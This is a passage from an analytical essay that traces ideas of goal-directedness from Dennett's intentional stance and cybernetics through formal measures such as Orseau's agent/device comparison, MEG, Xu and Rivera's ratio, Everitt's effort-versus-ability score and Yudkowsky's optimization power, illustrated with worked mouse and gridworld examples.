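Critics have often called Dennett an instrumentalist, someone who thinks that beliefs and desires are tools for prediction that don't name anything real, and he gave them good reason to. In 1971 he wrote that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), a reprinted essay from the early 1980s, quotes Dennett calling beliefs and desires "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action.

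Stich describes two robots that Dennett imagined as copies of a woman called Mary. Ruth works the way Mary does inside, and Sally produces the same actions by a quite different method. Both are equally predictable from the intentional stance, so they have the same beliefs and desires as Mary. For Dennett this is an advantage, because discoveries about the brain could never show that people have no beliefs. It also means he can't use any difference between Ruth and Sally to say that one has goals and the other only seems to.

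By 1981 Dennett had admitted that he sometimes invited the instrumentalist reading, and said he wanted to discourage it. He argued that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it works is an objective matter. In *Real Patterns* he compares beliefs to centers of gravity, which belong in physics even though nobody can find one by cutting an object open. He places himself between Jerry Fodor, who thought beliefs must be sentence-like structures in the brain, and Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs.

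Dennett also holds that patterns of belief have causal power. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take the sign to mean predicts this better than its color does. If changing what people believe reliably changes what they do, he sees no reason not to call the belief a cause. He declines to classify his view as realism or instrumentalism, saying that it is clearer than either label.

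This reply is a good answer to whether there is a pattern, but which pattern we treat as the system's goal can still depend on us, as it did for Jones and Brown. Sommerhoff's account leaves a similar choice open in the case of the hunter and the pheasant's fleas.

### Real goals and as-if goals

Another objection is that a thermostat behaves only *as if* it had a goal, while people really have goals. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts most of Dennett's view but does not want it to cover thermostats. Under his proposed "unity condition," we may explain behavior by beliefs and desires only if doing so unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

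Bennett imagines a water animal that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. We can describe everything it does as a response to one stimulus, so we don't need to say that it wants food. Another animal responds to many cues with many movements, and the situations share only the fact that it could get food in them, or that they resemble situations where it could. We need the idea of getting food to describe what these situations have in common. The one-move mouse probably fails this test if smell is its only cue.

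The unity condition looks a lot like plasticity. Bennett also requires the cues to vary, and he allows for mistakes, such as an animal pursuing something that only looks like food. There is no sign that he took this from the cybernetic tradition, but the resemblance suggests that people who start from prediction may need some of the same ideas to exclude trivial cases.

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replies that one theorist's unifying concept is another's inflated name for a collection of simple reflexes. He denies that any system is genuinely teleological, if this means that it would respond appropriately to every new circumstance. In his view, people just come closer to that ideal than thermostats do. He compares the ideal to a frictionless bearing, which no engineer can build. Some human engineers are brilliant and flexible, while others adopt whatever solution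 occurs to them, and he asks how flexible one would have to be to count as genuinely teleological.

Dennett thinks that errors also depend on interpretation. If a vending machine rejects a good coin, we call this an error because of what the machine's users want from it, not because of anything inside the machine. The same seems to be true of a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 17 degrees when it is set to 20. Dennett thinks more complex systems, including people, differ only in how much context there is to guide the interpretation.

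Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) reprints *True Believers* and five other essays with his later thoughts on each. According to Bennett, the book argues that we can't ascribe mental states to people without making assumptions about evolution, or what "Mother Nature" had in mind. Bennett objects that people ascribed beliefs and desires to one another for centuries before anyone thought of evolution. He thinks what matters is how an animal behaves, or would behave, in different environments, not how it came to be that way. This seems right as an account of how we recognize goals, but an animal's history could still help us decide between interpretations that fit its behavior equally well.

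### Do agents have to be rational?

The intentional stance starts by assuming perfect rationality, but people aren't perfectly rational. Stich gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands over the wrong change. Dennett had said that when a prediction fails, we first suspect we were wrong about what the person knew or wanted, and only later question his rationality. Stich's first thought would be that the boy isn't very good at arithmetic, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat Stich.

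An astronaut who miscalculates a setting and sends his craft into a spin is a similar case. We explain the accident by saying that he wanted to set the controls correctly, believed certain things and reasoned badly from them. Stich argues that this ordinary explanation makes no sense if only ideally rational systems have beliefs.

Dennett's early answer was that rationality is a norm and we shouldn't adjust it to fit the facts. Suppose a group of poor chess players make an average of three illegal moves per game without noticing. We wouldn't say that they are playing a different game whose rules allow three illegal moves. Likewise, he thought, a theory of belief shouldn't include an official allowance for mistakes. When someone's mistakes become too serious, we have to predict their behavior from the design stance instead.

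Dennett also relied on the idea that natural selection makes most creatures rational enough. Stich points out that selection favors beliefs that help an animal survive, whether or not they are true. An animal that gets sick from a food once may do well to avoid every food that looks similar, even if nearly all of them are safe.

Dennett's later essays answer this better. In *True Believers*, we start by assuming the agent is perfectly rational and revise downwards as needed. In *Real Patterns*, an interpretation can be useful even when it is often wrong, as long as we allow for the errors. The astronaut's mistake is then noise around a pattern that still predicts most of what he does.

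But treating mistakes as noise works best when they are random. If the boy at the lemonade stand always forgets to carry the one, his mistakes are as predictable as his successes. If we assume that he wants to give the right change and reasons perfectly, we will make the same wrong predictions every day. We would predict better if we assumed the same goal but included his bad arithmetic. This is close to Stich's proposal to keep the idea of an intentional system but remove the idealized rationality. Anyone measuring goals by prediction has to decide how many such mistakes to assume, because with enough of them we could fit almost any behavior to almost any goal.

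### What did Dennett say about cybernetics?

Dennett's examples are much like those of the cyberneticians. He uses thermostats, animals and computers, and ignores what they are made of. *True Believers* describes a thermostat that turns off the boiler as soon as it comes to believe the room is warm enough. *Intentional Systems* mentions a "goal-directed computer" and says we have to specify its goals in the same way as desires.

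Yet neither essay mentions Wiener, Rosenblueth, Bigelow, Sommerhoff or Ashby, or uses the word "cybernetics." Nor does *Real Patterns*. It does cite William Wimsatt, who had written about feedback in 1970, but it cites a different paper, for a point about how anteaters perceive ants. Dennett mostly credits philosophers such as Brentano, W. V. Quine and Elizabeth Anscombe. He could have picked up cybernetic ideas indirectly, for example through artificial intelligence, but these essays contain no evidence that he derived the stance from cybernetics.

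For Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, negative feedback was what made behavior teleological. In Dennett's terms, it belongs to the design stance, because it explains how a device works. Dennett says that a theory that mentions signals or commands takes out a "loan" of intelligence, since it assumes that something inside the system can understand them. The theorist must then find a mechanism that does the same job without understanding anything. We take out a small loan when we say that a thermostat wants the room warm, and a feedback loop can supply the mechanism. Finding the loop doesn't show whether the description was worth using, because that depends on how much it improves our predictions of the thermostat.

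Much later, Dennett came closer to the older vocabulary of cybernetics. In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) argue that biologists ascribe functions to cells and their parts while denying that this commits them to any teleology. They write that "single cells' homeostatic goals are roughly the size of one cell" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020). Homeostasis was Cannon's word for bodily self-regulation, which Ashby had set out to define precisely. Levin and Dennett rank agents by the scale of their goals, from the tiny goals of a cell to the larger goals of tissues, animals and swarms.

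## How do behavioral-fit measures turn prediction into a score?

If we assume the 80% mouse wants cheese, we can shorten a 100-day record of its moves by about 28 bits. Behavioral-fit measures turn reductions like this into a score. Someone who takes the intentional stance can use judgment to decide how many mistakes to expect from a system with a given goal, and what the stance's predictions should improve on, but a formula has to specify both exactly.

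### Working backwards from behavior to a goal

Psychologists already had models that infer a goal from behavior. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people interpret one another by running a model of planning in reverse. The model gives the probability of each action for a roughly rational agent with certain goals and beliefs, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal given the actions. In three experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and inferred their goals. The researchers tested how well versions of the model with different prior assumptions about which goals were likely predicted those inferences. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes later models of this kind that closely match how people infer preferences, costs and habits.

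AI researchers have a similar method, called inverse reinforcement learning. They start with an agent's behavior and, as Levine puts it, try to deduce the utility that the agent is effectively maximizing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given as a number, and the task is to find a policy that earns a lot of it.

Both methods assume that a system has a goal and infer which one. Suppose we think a mouse is equally likely to like or dislike cheese, and that with either goal it makes the right move 80% of the time. After one move towards the cheese, the probability that it likes cheese is 80%, and after three such moves it is 98%. The always-left mouse moves towards the cheese on half the days and away from it on the others, so the probability keeps returning to 50%. Neither goal describes this mouse, but the calculation cannot show that, and its result looks like uncertainty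 about whether the mouse likes cheese.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues add the missing alternative by describing any system either as a *device* or as an *agent*. A device follows a rule that gives the probability of its next output from its past inputs and outputs. An agent has a utility function and, apart from some mistakes, produces the outputs that would maximize that utility in its environment.

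Three informal examples come from Dennett. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground, because the desire would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current position. But a full description of its rule would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

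To get a score, Orseau and colleagues average the probability of the observed behavior over all the device descriptions, which gives M_d, and over all the agent descriptions, which gives M_g. They treat the two classes as equally likely in advance, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Averaging penalizes flexible classes because a class that can fit almost any behavior spreads its probability over many behaviors and assigns little to the one that occurred.

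#### How much should a complicated description cost?

In the most general version of the theory, a description that takes ℓ bits to write gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it. Ray Solomonoff introduced this weighting in the 1960s. It causes a problem here because one possible device is a program that takes any goal and works out how to pursue it. We can turn any agent description into a device description by adding this program, whose length is fixed. However long we watch, the agent description's advantage over the device description can never exceed that fixed number of bits.

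Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for the time they take to compute, so a device that plans receives a large penalty. But agent descriptions receive no such penalty for their planning, so now everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function. They offer this only as an example of a correction, without a argument for a factor of exactly two. The classification of systems near the boundary, such as the thermostat, could easily depend on that factor.

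#### The triangle and the balloons

The experiments use simpler classes. A triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Modeled as a device, the triangle chooses each move based on what is in front of it and the direction of its last move. With 24 such situations and four possible moves, there are more than 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Modeled as an agent, its goal is to reach one of the four balloons. It makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the other moves at random. Orseau and colleagues average over every ε from 0 to 1, so they don't have to decide in advance how competent the agent is.

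The table lists each description's score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the path. Lower is better, and each unit lower means the description assigned the path about 2.7 times as much probability.

| What the triangle does | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
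| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon favors the hypothesis that the triangle is an agent by more than 900 to 1. Even with 30 wasted steps, the slow path to the blue balloon also favors an agent, because it is hard to reach that balloon at all by reacting only to the next square.

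Some of the other results depend on what the two classes contain. Orseau and colleagues say that the wall-following triangle stops looking like an agent that wants to avoid walls once we notice the simple rule it follows. But the only goals they tested were the four balloons, so their result shows only that the rule explains the triangle's movement better than wanting a balloon does. They did not compare the rule with wanting to avoid walls. The triangle that changes its mind counts as an agent only because the agent descriptions in that test include a small chance of switching goals at each step. Without that chance, the agent description's score rises to 92.1, which is worse than the device description's score, and the triangle counts as a device.

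For the random triangle, giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would produce a log loss of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is lower than the loss under either description. Neither describes the triangle well, but the formula still gives it a 92% probability of being a device, because it assumes that one of the two classes must be right.

We can apply the same formulas to ten days of each mouse's moves, with the cheese on each side for five days and cheese as the only possible goal. The probability of being an agent is 77% for the cheese-seeking mouse, 65% for the 80% mouse if it misses once on each side, and 1% for the always-left mouse. The cheese-avoiding mouse also gets 77%, because the average over ε includes agents that nearly always make the wrong move. All of these mice are easy to describe as devices. The agent description has a small advantage because it has one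 adjustable number, the error rate, while the device description has a separate probability for each smell.

#### Doubts about the comparison

Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's assumptions and background knowledge. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues similarly that whether a system, such as a thermostat, has agency depends on the reference frame we choose.

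McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, go further and question whether we can distinguish agents from non-agents by starting with a well-defined class of each. They prove that a policy is the unique best one for some combination of environment and goal exactly when it is deterministic. By this standard, the always-left mouse fits a goal as well as the cheese-seeking mouse does, and only the 80% mouse fails. The theorem allows any environment and any goal, however contrived, so comparisons between restricted classes could still be useful, but their results would depend largely on which environments and goals are allowed.

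In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo check whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with the system having beliefs, updating them rationally, and acting optimally on them. This check doesn't compare predictions, and it gives a yes or no for each interpretation instead of a behavioral-fit measure's degree of fit.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, MEG, compares a goal's predictions with chance, so it doesn't require a class of devices. It also handles mistakes differently.

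Suppose the goal of getting cheese is worth +1 for cheese and −1 for none. A mouse that always gets the cheese has an expected utility of 1, one that never does has −1, and the rest fall in between. If we predicted that every mouse that wants cheese always gets it, a single miss by a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time would prove the prediction wrong. MacDermott and colleagues therefore make a separate prediction for each level of expected utility that a policy could reach.

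Many policies can reach the same level of success. A mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time if it succeeds 80% of the time on each side, but also if it always succeeds on the left and succeeds 60% of the time on the right. MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random policy at each level, meaning the one with the highest entropy. The first policy has an entropy of 0.50 nats per move and the second 0.34, so they predict the first. This follows the physicist Edwin Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, under which a prediction should build in nothing beyond what we have assumed. We have assumed only a goal and a level of success, which give no reason to expect the mouse to do better on the left.

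When there is a single decision, these policies have the form

π(action | observation) = exp(β × expected utility of the action) / (sum of the same expression over all actions).

β represents how strongly the goal guides the mouse's choice. At β = 0, the mouse picks a side at random. As β grows, the mouse approaches perfect success, and when β is negative, it tends to avoid the cheese. For the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time, β = ln 2, which gives a success probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8.

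MEG is the score of whichever of these policies best predicts the real one:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(D | observation) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, π′ is a predicted policy, D is a decision with *n* options, and the sum runs over all the system's decisions. E_π is the average over the actions the system takes. The term ln(1/n) is the score for guessing at random.

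#### The four mice

Suppose a mouse moves towards the cheese with probability *p*, and we predict that it will do so with probability *q*. The score is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) + ln 2.

This is highest when *q* equals *p*.

| Mouse | Best prediction of moving towards the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese-seeking | 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.19 |
| Always-left | 50% | 0 |
| Cheese-avoiding | 0% | 0.69 |

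For the 80% mouse, the best prediction scores −0.50 and random guessing scores −0.69, a gain of 0.19. This is the same saving as before in different units, since 28 bits over 100 days is 0.28 bits, or 0.19 nats, per move. The always-left mouse moves towards the cheese half the time, so the best prediction based on the cheese is no better than random guessing, and the gain is zero. It gets the same score as a mouse that moves at random, even though its moves are perfectly regular.

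MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the strength of the evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Each move of the cheese-seeking mouse multiplies the odds in favor of the goal-directed policy by e^0.69, or 2, so ten moves multiply them by 1,024. Ten typical moves by the 80% mouse multiply them by only about 7.

With the minus sign that MacDermott and colleagues allow for policies that do worse than chance, the cheese-avoiding mouse would score −0.69.

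#### What MacDermott and colleagues prove

Multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. This matters because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. MEG grew out of Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy approach to inverse reinforcement learning, which lacks this property if we supply our own utility function. With β fixed at 1, the predictions for the cheese-seeking mouse score −0.13 when cheese is worth +1 and its absence −1, and −0.018 when we double both numbers. The mouse would seem to want cheese more only because we had changed the scale. MEG avoids this by searching over β, since halving β cancels the doubling. The multiplier can also be negative, so seeking and avoiding get equal scores.

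MEG is never negative, because the predictions always include choosing uniformly at random. Its maximum is the sum of ln *n* over all decisions, where *n* is the number of options at each decision. This is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 1.39 for two such choices. A system reaches this maximum if its policy is the single best or the single worst. If two of four moves are equally good, we can't predict which of them even a perfect agent will choose, so the score for that move is at most ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.69.

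A system that cannot affect a goal has a MEG of zero for that goal. If a mouse's moves make no difference to tomorrow's weather, every policy gets the same expected utility from sunshine. The most random policy with that expected utility is to choose moves at random, so assuming that the mouse wants sunshine doesn't help predict where it goes.

#### When we don't know the goal

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for every utility function in some set and take the highest score. We have to choose which outcomes these functions can depend on. The always-left mouse still scores 0 if they depend only on whether it gets cheese, but it scores 0.69 if they depend on which square it ends in, because wanting the left square predicts every move.

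"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also proves a result about means and ends. Suppose a mouse eats cheese in order to be full, and its moves affect its fullness only through whether it reaches the cheese. Then its MEG with respect to reaching the cheese is at least as high as its MEG with respect to being full. An observer looking for evidence of a distant goal can therefore look at the steps that lead to it, provided the behavior affects the goal only through those steps.

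### Tests in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes blows it one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The goal square is worth +10, cliff squares −10 and all other squares −1.

For a known goal, the algorithm adjusts β until the predicted policy earns the same expected utility as the real one. This always gives the best prediction, because the score has a single peak. For an unknown goal, a small neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network as well. That search can stop short of the best prediction, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score.

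In one experiment, they enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each size.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the known goal | MEG for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say the known-goal score falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of trying. In their figures, the score falls up to three goal squares but rises again at four. The unknown-goal score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that includes only those squares predicts its path better than the goal the experimenters gave it.

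In the first row, the unknown-goal score is lower than the known-goal score. This couldn't happen with a perfect search and a flexible enough network, because the known goal would be among the candidates. The gap of 3.5 gives some idea of how much the algorithm can miss, even in a grid of 40 squares.

In the other experiment, they made the agent act at random more and more often.

| Value of ε | MEG for the known goal | MEG for an unknown goal |
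|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero, as they should, but the known-goal score is surprisingly low at the start. An optimal policy for a single goal square scores 37.8, while a policy that acts at random a tenth of the time scores only 2.4.

The likely explanation is that MEG assumes an agent makes a mistake less often the more utility the mistake loses, so an agent that cares much about the goal should hardly ever step off the cliff. The agents in this experiment made mistakes without regard to how much utility they lost. MEG can account for so many serious mistakes only by setting β very low, which makes its predictions barely better than chance. When the goal is unknown, the algorithm can look for a utility function under which those mistakes lose little. These agents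 satisfy Orseau and colleagues' assumption about noise exactly, so their method would probably treat the same behavior as that of a competent agent with occasional lapses. This difference between the methods doesn't show up in the mouse example because the mice can make only one kind of mistake.

### Scoring a policy by where it might have come from

Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for a measure that is easier to compute. They imagine two ways of generating a policy. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that does well by it. Their score is the ratio

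G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

The one-move mouse has four deterministic policies: seek, avoid, always left and always right. If the random reward depends only on getting cheese, half the rewards lead to seeking and half to avoiding. The cheese-seeking and cheese-avoiding mice each score ½ ÷ ¼, or 2, and the always-left mouse scores 0. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which matches MEG for the first two mice. But if we draw a separate reward for each combination of move and cheese position, all four policies are equally likely, so every mouse scores 1.

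For larger problems, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict how a policy was generated, then calculate G from its predictions. They tested this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, since policies with a reward to pursue tended not to.

They also propose comparing sparse rewards, which depend on only a few states, with rewards spread over every state, reasoning that a sparse reward is a simpler goal and takes more foresight to pursue. Their classifier did not distinguish the two well in the small environments. They then tested an analogue on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, which they trained on math problems using either every word fragment in the text or a random few. A classifier that used the model's internal activations could distinguish the two training methods, even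 after training on a different set of problems. This shows that the training method leaves a trace, but not that the trace is goal-directedness, since nobody had established that training on fewer fragments gives a model more of a goal.

Xu and Rivera also describe a 2023 proposal by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, which compares description lengths. A policy scores highly if some goal has a much shorter description than any policy that achieves that goal at least as well as the policy being scored. This makes precise the point about AlphaGo, whose aim can be described much more briefly than its weights. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that would require searching over all utility functions and all programs.

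### Separating effort from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, confuse having a goal with being good at reaching it. They define goal-directedness as the share of a system's ability that it puts to use:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with its abilities − random result).

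The 80% mouse's score on this measure depends on how accurate its nose is. If the nose is wrong one time in five, the mouse is doing as well as it can and scores 1. If the nose is perfect, it scores 0.6. The always-left mouse scores 0, and the cheese-avoiding mouse scores −1 if its nose is perfect.

The objection is only partly fair to MEG, because MEG gives its top score even to a mouse that never gets any cheese. MEG can also account for a poor sense of smell if we include it in the model. If the smell is wrong one time in five, always following it is the only optimal policy, and a mouse that does so scores 0.69 instead of 0.19. This requires knowing about the mouse's sense of smell, but Everitt and colleagues also have to measure a system's abilities before they score it.

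Everitt and colleagues measure goal-directedness by breaking tasks into parts. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using a measuring tool whose readings vary slightly. They first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, then simulated how well it would build if it measured as carefully during the larger task. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 did worse than the simulation, often because they took too few measurements. The researchers' formula compares actual and simulated results and doesn't predict individual actions, so it isn't strictly a behavioral-fit measure. But the simulation estimates how well a language model could do with the abilities it has, which behavioral-fit measures leave to whoever builds the predictive model.

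*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports another kind of mistake. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to find its way to a goal square in a maze, and compared its moves with the best ones. Rotating or reflecting the maze made no significant difference. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. Both ways of modeling noise would miss this pattern, because one treats all mistakes alike and the other sorts them by how much they set the model back, not by whether they lead towards the key. We could call the key a distraction or a second goal, but we can't tell which it is from a score for the official goal alone.

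### What these works take from Dennett

Baker and colleagues' inverse planning puts the essence of earlier, qualitative approaches into probabilistic terms. Among these approaches, they cite Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* and the "teleological stance" from a 1995 study of one-year-old infants by György Gergely and colleagues.

Among these papers, *Agents and Devices* draws on Dennett the most. It quotes his 2009 essay *Intentional Systems Theory* to define the physical and intentional stances, and it explicitly leaves out the design stance. However, describing a system as a device arguably resembles taking the design stance, since a rule such as "turn right at a wall" describes how the system works without mentioning physics or what it is made of.

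MacDermott and colleagues cite *The Intentional Stance* only for the claim that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They get the rest of MEG from Jaynes and Ziebart. Xu and Rivera say the 2009 essay inspired their approach, and they compare their formula with Orseau and colleagues' at length. Everitt and colleagues cite Dennett only to support the statement that goal-directedness is a key property of agents, which is too general to be a source for their formula.

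*Agents and Devices*, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* don't cite Rosenblueth, Wiener, Bigelow, Sommerhoff or Ashby. Yet for the four mice, MEG equals H(R) − H_D(R), a quantity in Ashby's law of requisite variety. This is the amount by which knowing where the cheese is reduces uncertainty about the mouse's move, and its values are 0.69, 0.19, 0 and 0.69 nats. The two measures match because the example is symmetric. For the lopsided mouse, which always succeeds on the left and succeeds 60% of the time on the right, Ashby's quantity is 0.27 nats and MEG is 0.19, because MEG doesn't count a regularity that the goal doesn't predict.

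## How do outcome-robustness measures score steering, and whom do they cite?

An outcome-robustness measure can require much less information than a behavioral-fit measure, which requires data on what a system does in each situation. Sometimes a single result is enough. Yudkowsky, Flint, and Lee and McShea each proposed an outcome-robustness measure, and they credit very different sources.

### Optimization power

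Yudkowsky calculates optimization power by turning the share of outcomes at least as preferred as the one reached into bits:

OP(x) = −log₂(outcomes at least as preferred as x ÷ all possible outcomes).

An outcome in the top trillionth scores about 40 bits. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because most of what minds produce is far rarer than one in a trillion. Shuffling the letters of a book at random would take vastly more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

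If the only outcomes are cheese and no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese scores 1 bit when it gets some, since one of the two outcomes is at least that good. It scores 0 when it gets none, since both outcomes are at least that good. Averaging over many days gives the following scores.

| Mouse | Average bits if the goal is cheese | Average bits if the goal is no cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese-seeking | 1 | 0 |
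| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Always-left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheese-avoiding | 0 | 1 |

The always-left mouse gets its half bit by luck, and a mouse that moved at random would get the same. Random behavior therefore scores above zero on this measure, whereas it scores zero on MEG. With eight equally likely outcomes, a system picking at random averages about 1.1 bits, and with more outcomes the average approaches 1.44 bits.

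The score also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If we instead count the nine squares of a three-by-three grid, only one of which has cheese, reaching the cheese scores 3.17 bits, even though the mouse is no better at finding it.

Yudkowsky points out that this is a kind of entropy, calculated relative to a preference ordering. He imagines a switch that will either save or destroy the world, and we don't know which way it is set. Forcing it to the right setting removes one bit of uncertainty. The second law of thermodynamics requires that bit of entropy to go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat, but we have no preference about the photon. Ashby also measured regulation by the entropy of outcomes, but his later definition didn't depend on which outcome the regulator held constant. Yudkowsky's preference ordering separates the first mouse in the table from the last.

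Several readers objected that the formula ignores effort, such as how many attempts a system made or how long it took. One of them compared an optimizer that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak among many. The second seems more powerful, but the two get equal scores if the same small fraction of each landscape is at least as high as the point reached. Yudkowsky replied that he was only measuring the size of the target, because how hard a search is depends on who is searching. Chess, for example, is difficult for people but might be effortless for a much greater mind.

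### When is it worth supposing there is a mind?

Suppose 30 coin flips produce a jumbled sequence. If we say a mind wanted exactly that sequence, the result scores 30 bits, because only one of the 2³⁰ possible sequences is that good. We could say the same of any sequence, so a high score means little if we choose the preferences after seeing the outcome.

Yudkowsky answers that supposing a mind has to shorten the overall description, a test he likens to Minimum Message Length, a version of Occam's razor. Specifying which sequence the mind wanted takes 30 bits, as many as listing the flips, so supposing a mind saves nothing. It would save something if the same preferences also predicted the next 30 flips. In his accounting, we use some of our evidence to infer that a mind exists, what it wants and how powerful it is, and the resulting predictions have to be worth more than the evidence we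 used.

The post uses Dennett's phrase "intentional stance" without naming him, and its test serves the same purpose as his reply about the lectern. Yudkowsky also remarks that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the stance to predict people. Nozick's Martians are in that position. He names no one from cybernetics. His formula scores outcomes, but his stated reason for treating something as an optimizer comes from the tradition behind the behavioral-fit measures.

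Yudkowsky comes closer to Sommerhoff and Ashby in one remark, where he says that talk of optimization is better than a mechanical explanation when we can disturb a system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps but still predict a narrow final outcome. For example, if we close a few streets, we may not know which way a commuter will drive, but we can still expect her to arrive at work. This describes persistence and plasticity quite well. However, he presents it as a criterion about what an observer can predict, and his formula doesn't include the disturbances.

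The score alone also can't tell us how strongly an outcome indicates an optimizer, because we need to know how likely the outcome is with an optimizer as well as without one. Yudkowsky says that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer because they would be surprising without one. A commenter compared this to a well-known mistake with p-values. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimizer, even though it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring without one.

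### Unlikely compared with what?

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely in the absence of optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system doesn't act or takes some standard action. The score is then

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x by default).

The optimization power of an action is the average of this score over the outcomes that the action might produce.

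The score depends heavily on the choice of default. If the default mouse moves at random, getting the cheese scores 1 bit. If the default mouse already succeeds 80% of the time, it scores 0.32 bits. If the default mouse sits still and never gets any cheese, the score is infinite.

One commenter argued that choosing the default is the whole problem. The measure should reflect that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, but we can't write down the right default probabilities without already knowing which results are easy and which are hard. Another commenter was troubled that the score falls as we learn more about how a system works, so nothing would count as an optimizer to someone who knew everything. A defender of the measure answered that more knowledge makes the outcome less surprising to us without making the system any less of an optimizer. This is a fair defense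 of the concept, but on this view the score still depends on what the observer knows.

The post also tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another. Coming second out of three should count for more when second place is nearly as good as first. One proposal measures every outcome's utility relative to the worst possible outcome, then calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For the mice, all of this utility comes from getting cheese, so the share is 100% and even a success scores 0 bits. If we add an outcome that is far worse than going without cheese but has no chance of happening, a success scores almost 1 bit. The post rejects the proposal because of this sensitivity to the worst outcome.

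Another variant comes from the AI researcher John Wentworth, who showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the expected length of the world's description, using a code that gives better outcomes shorter descriptions. With utilities of +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, the code uses 0.32 bits for cheese and 2.32 bits for no cheese, so success saves 2 bits. Doubling both utilities raises the saving to 4 bits, but as the post points out, the extra bits are just the extra units of utility relabelled. MacDermott and colleagues avoided this problem by searching over β. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* offers no utility-based formula that avoids both faults.

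### Flint's optimizing systems

Suppose one computer program calculates the square root of two, and another prints a stored copy of the answer. Both end with the same number, so they have the same optimization power. Flint distinguishes them by interfering with the programs while they run.

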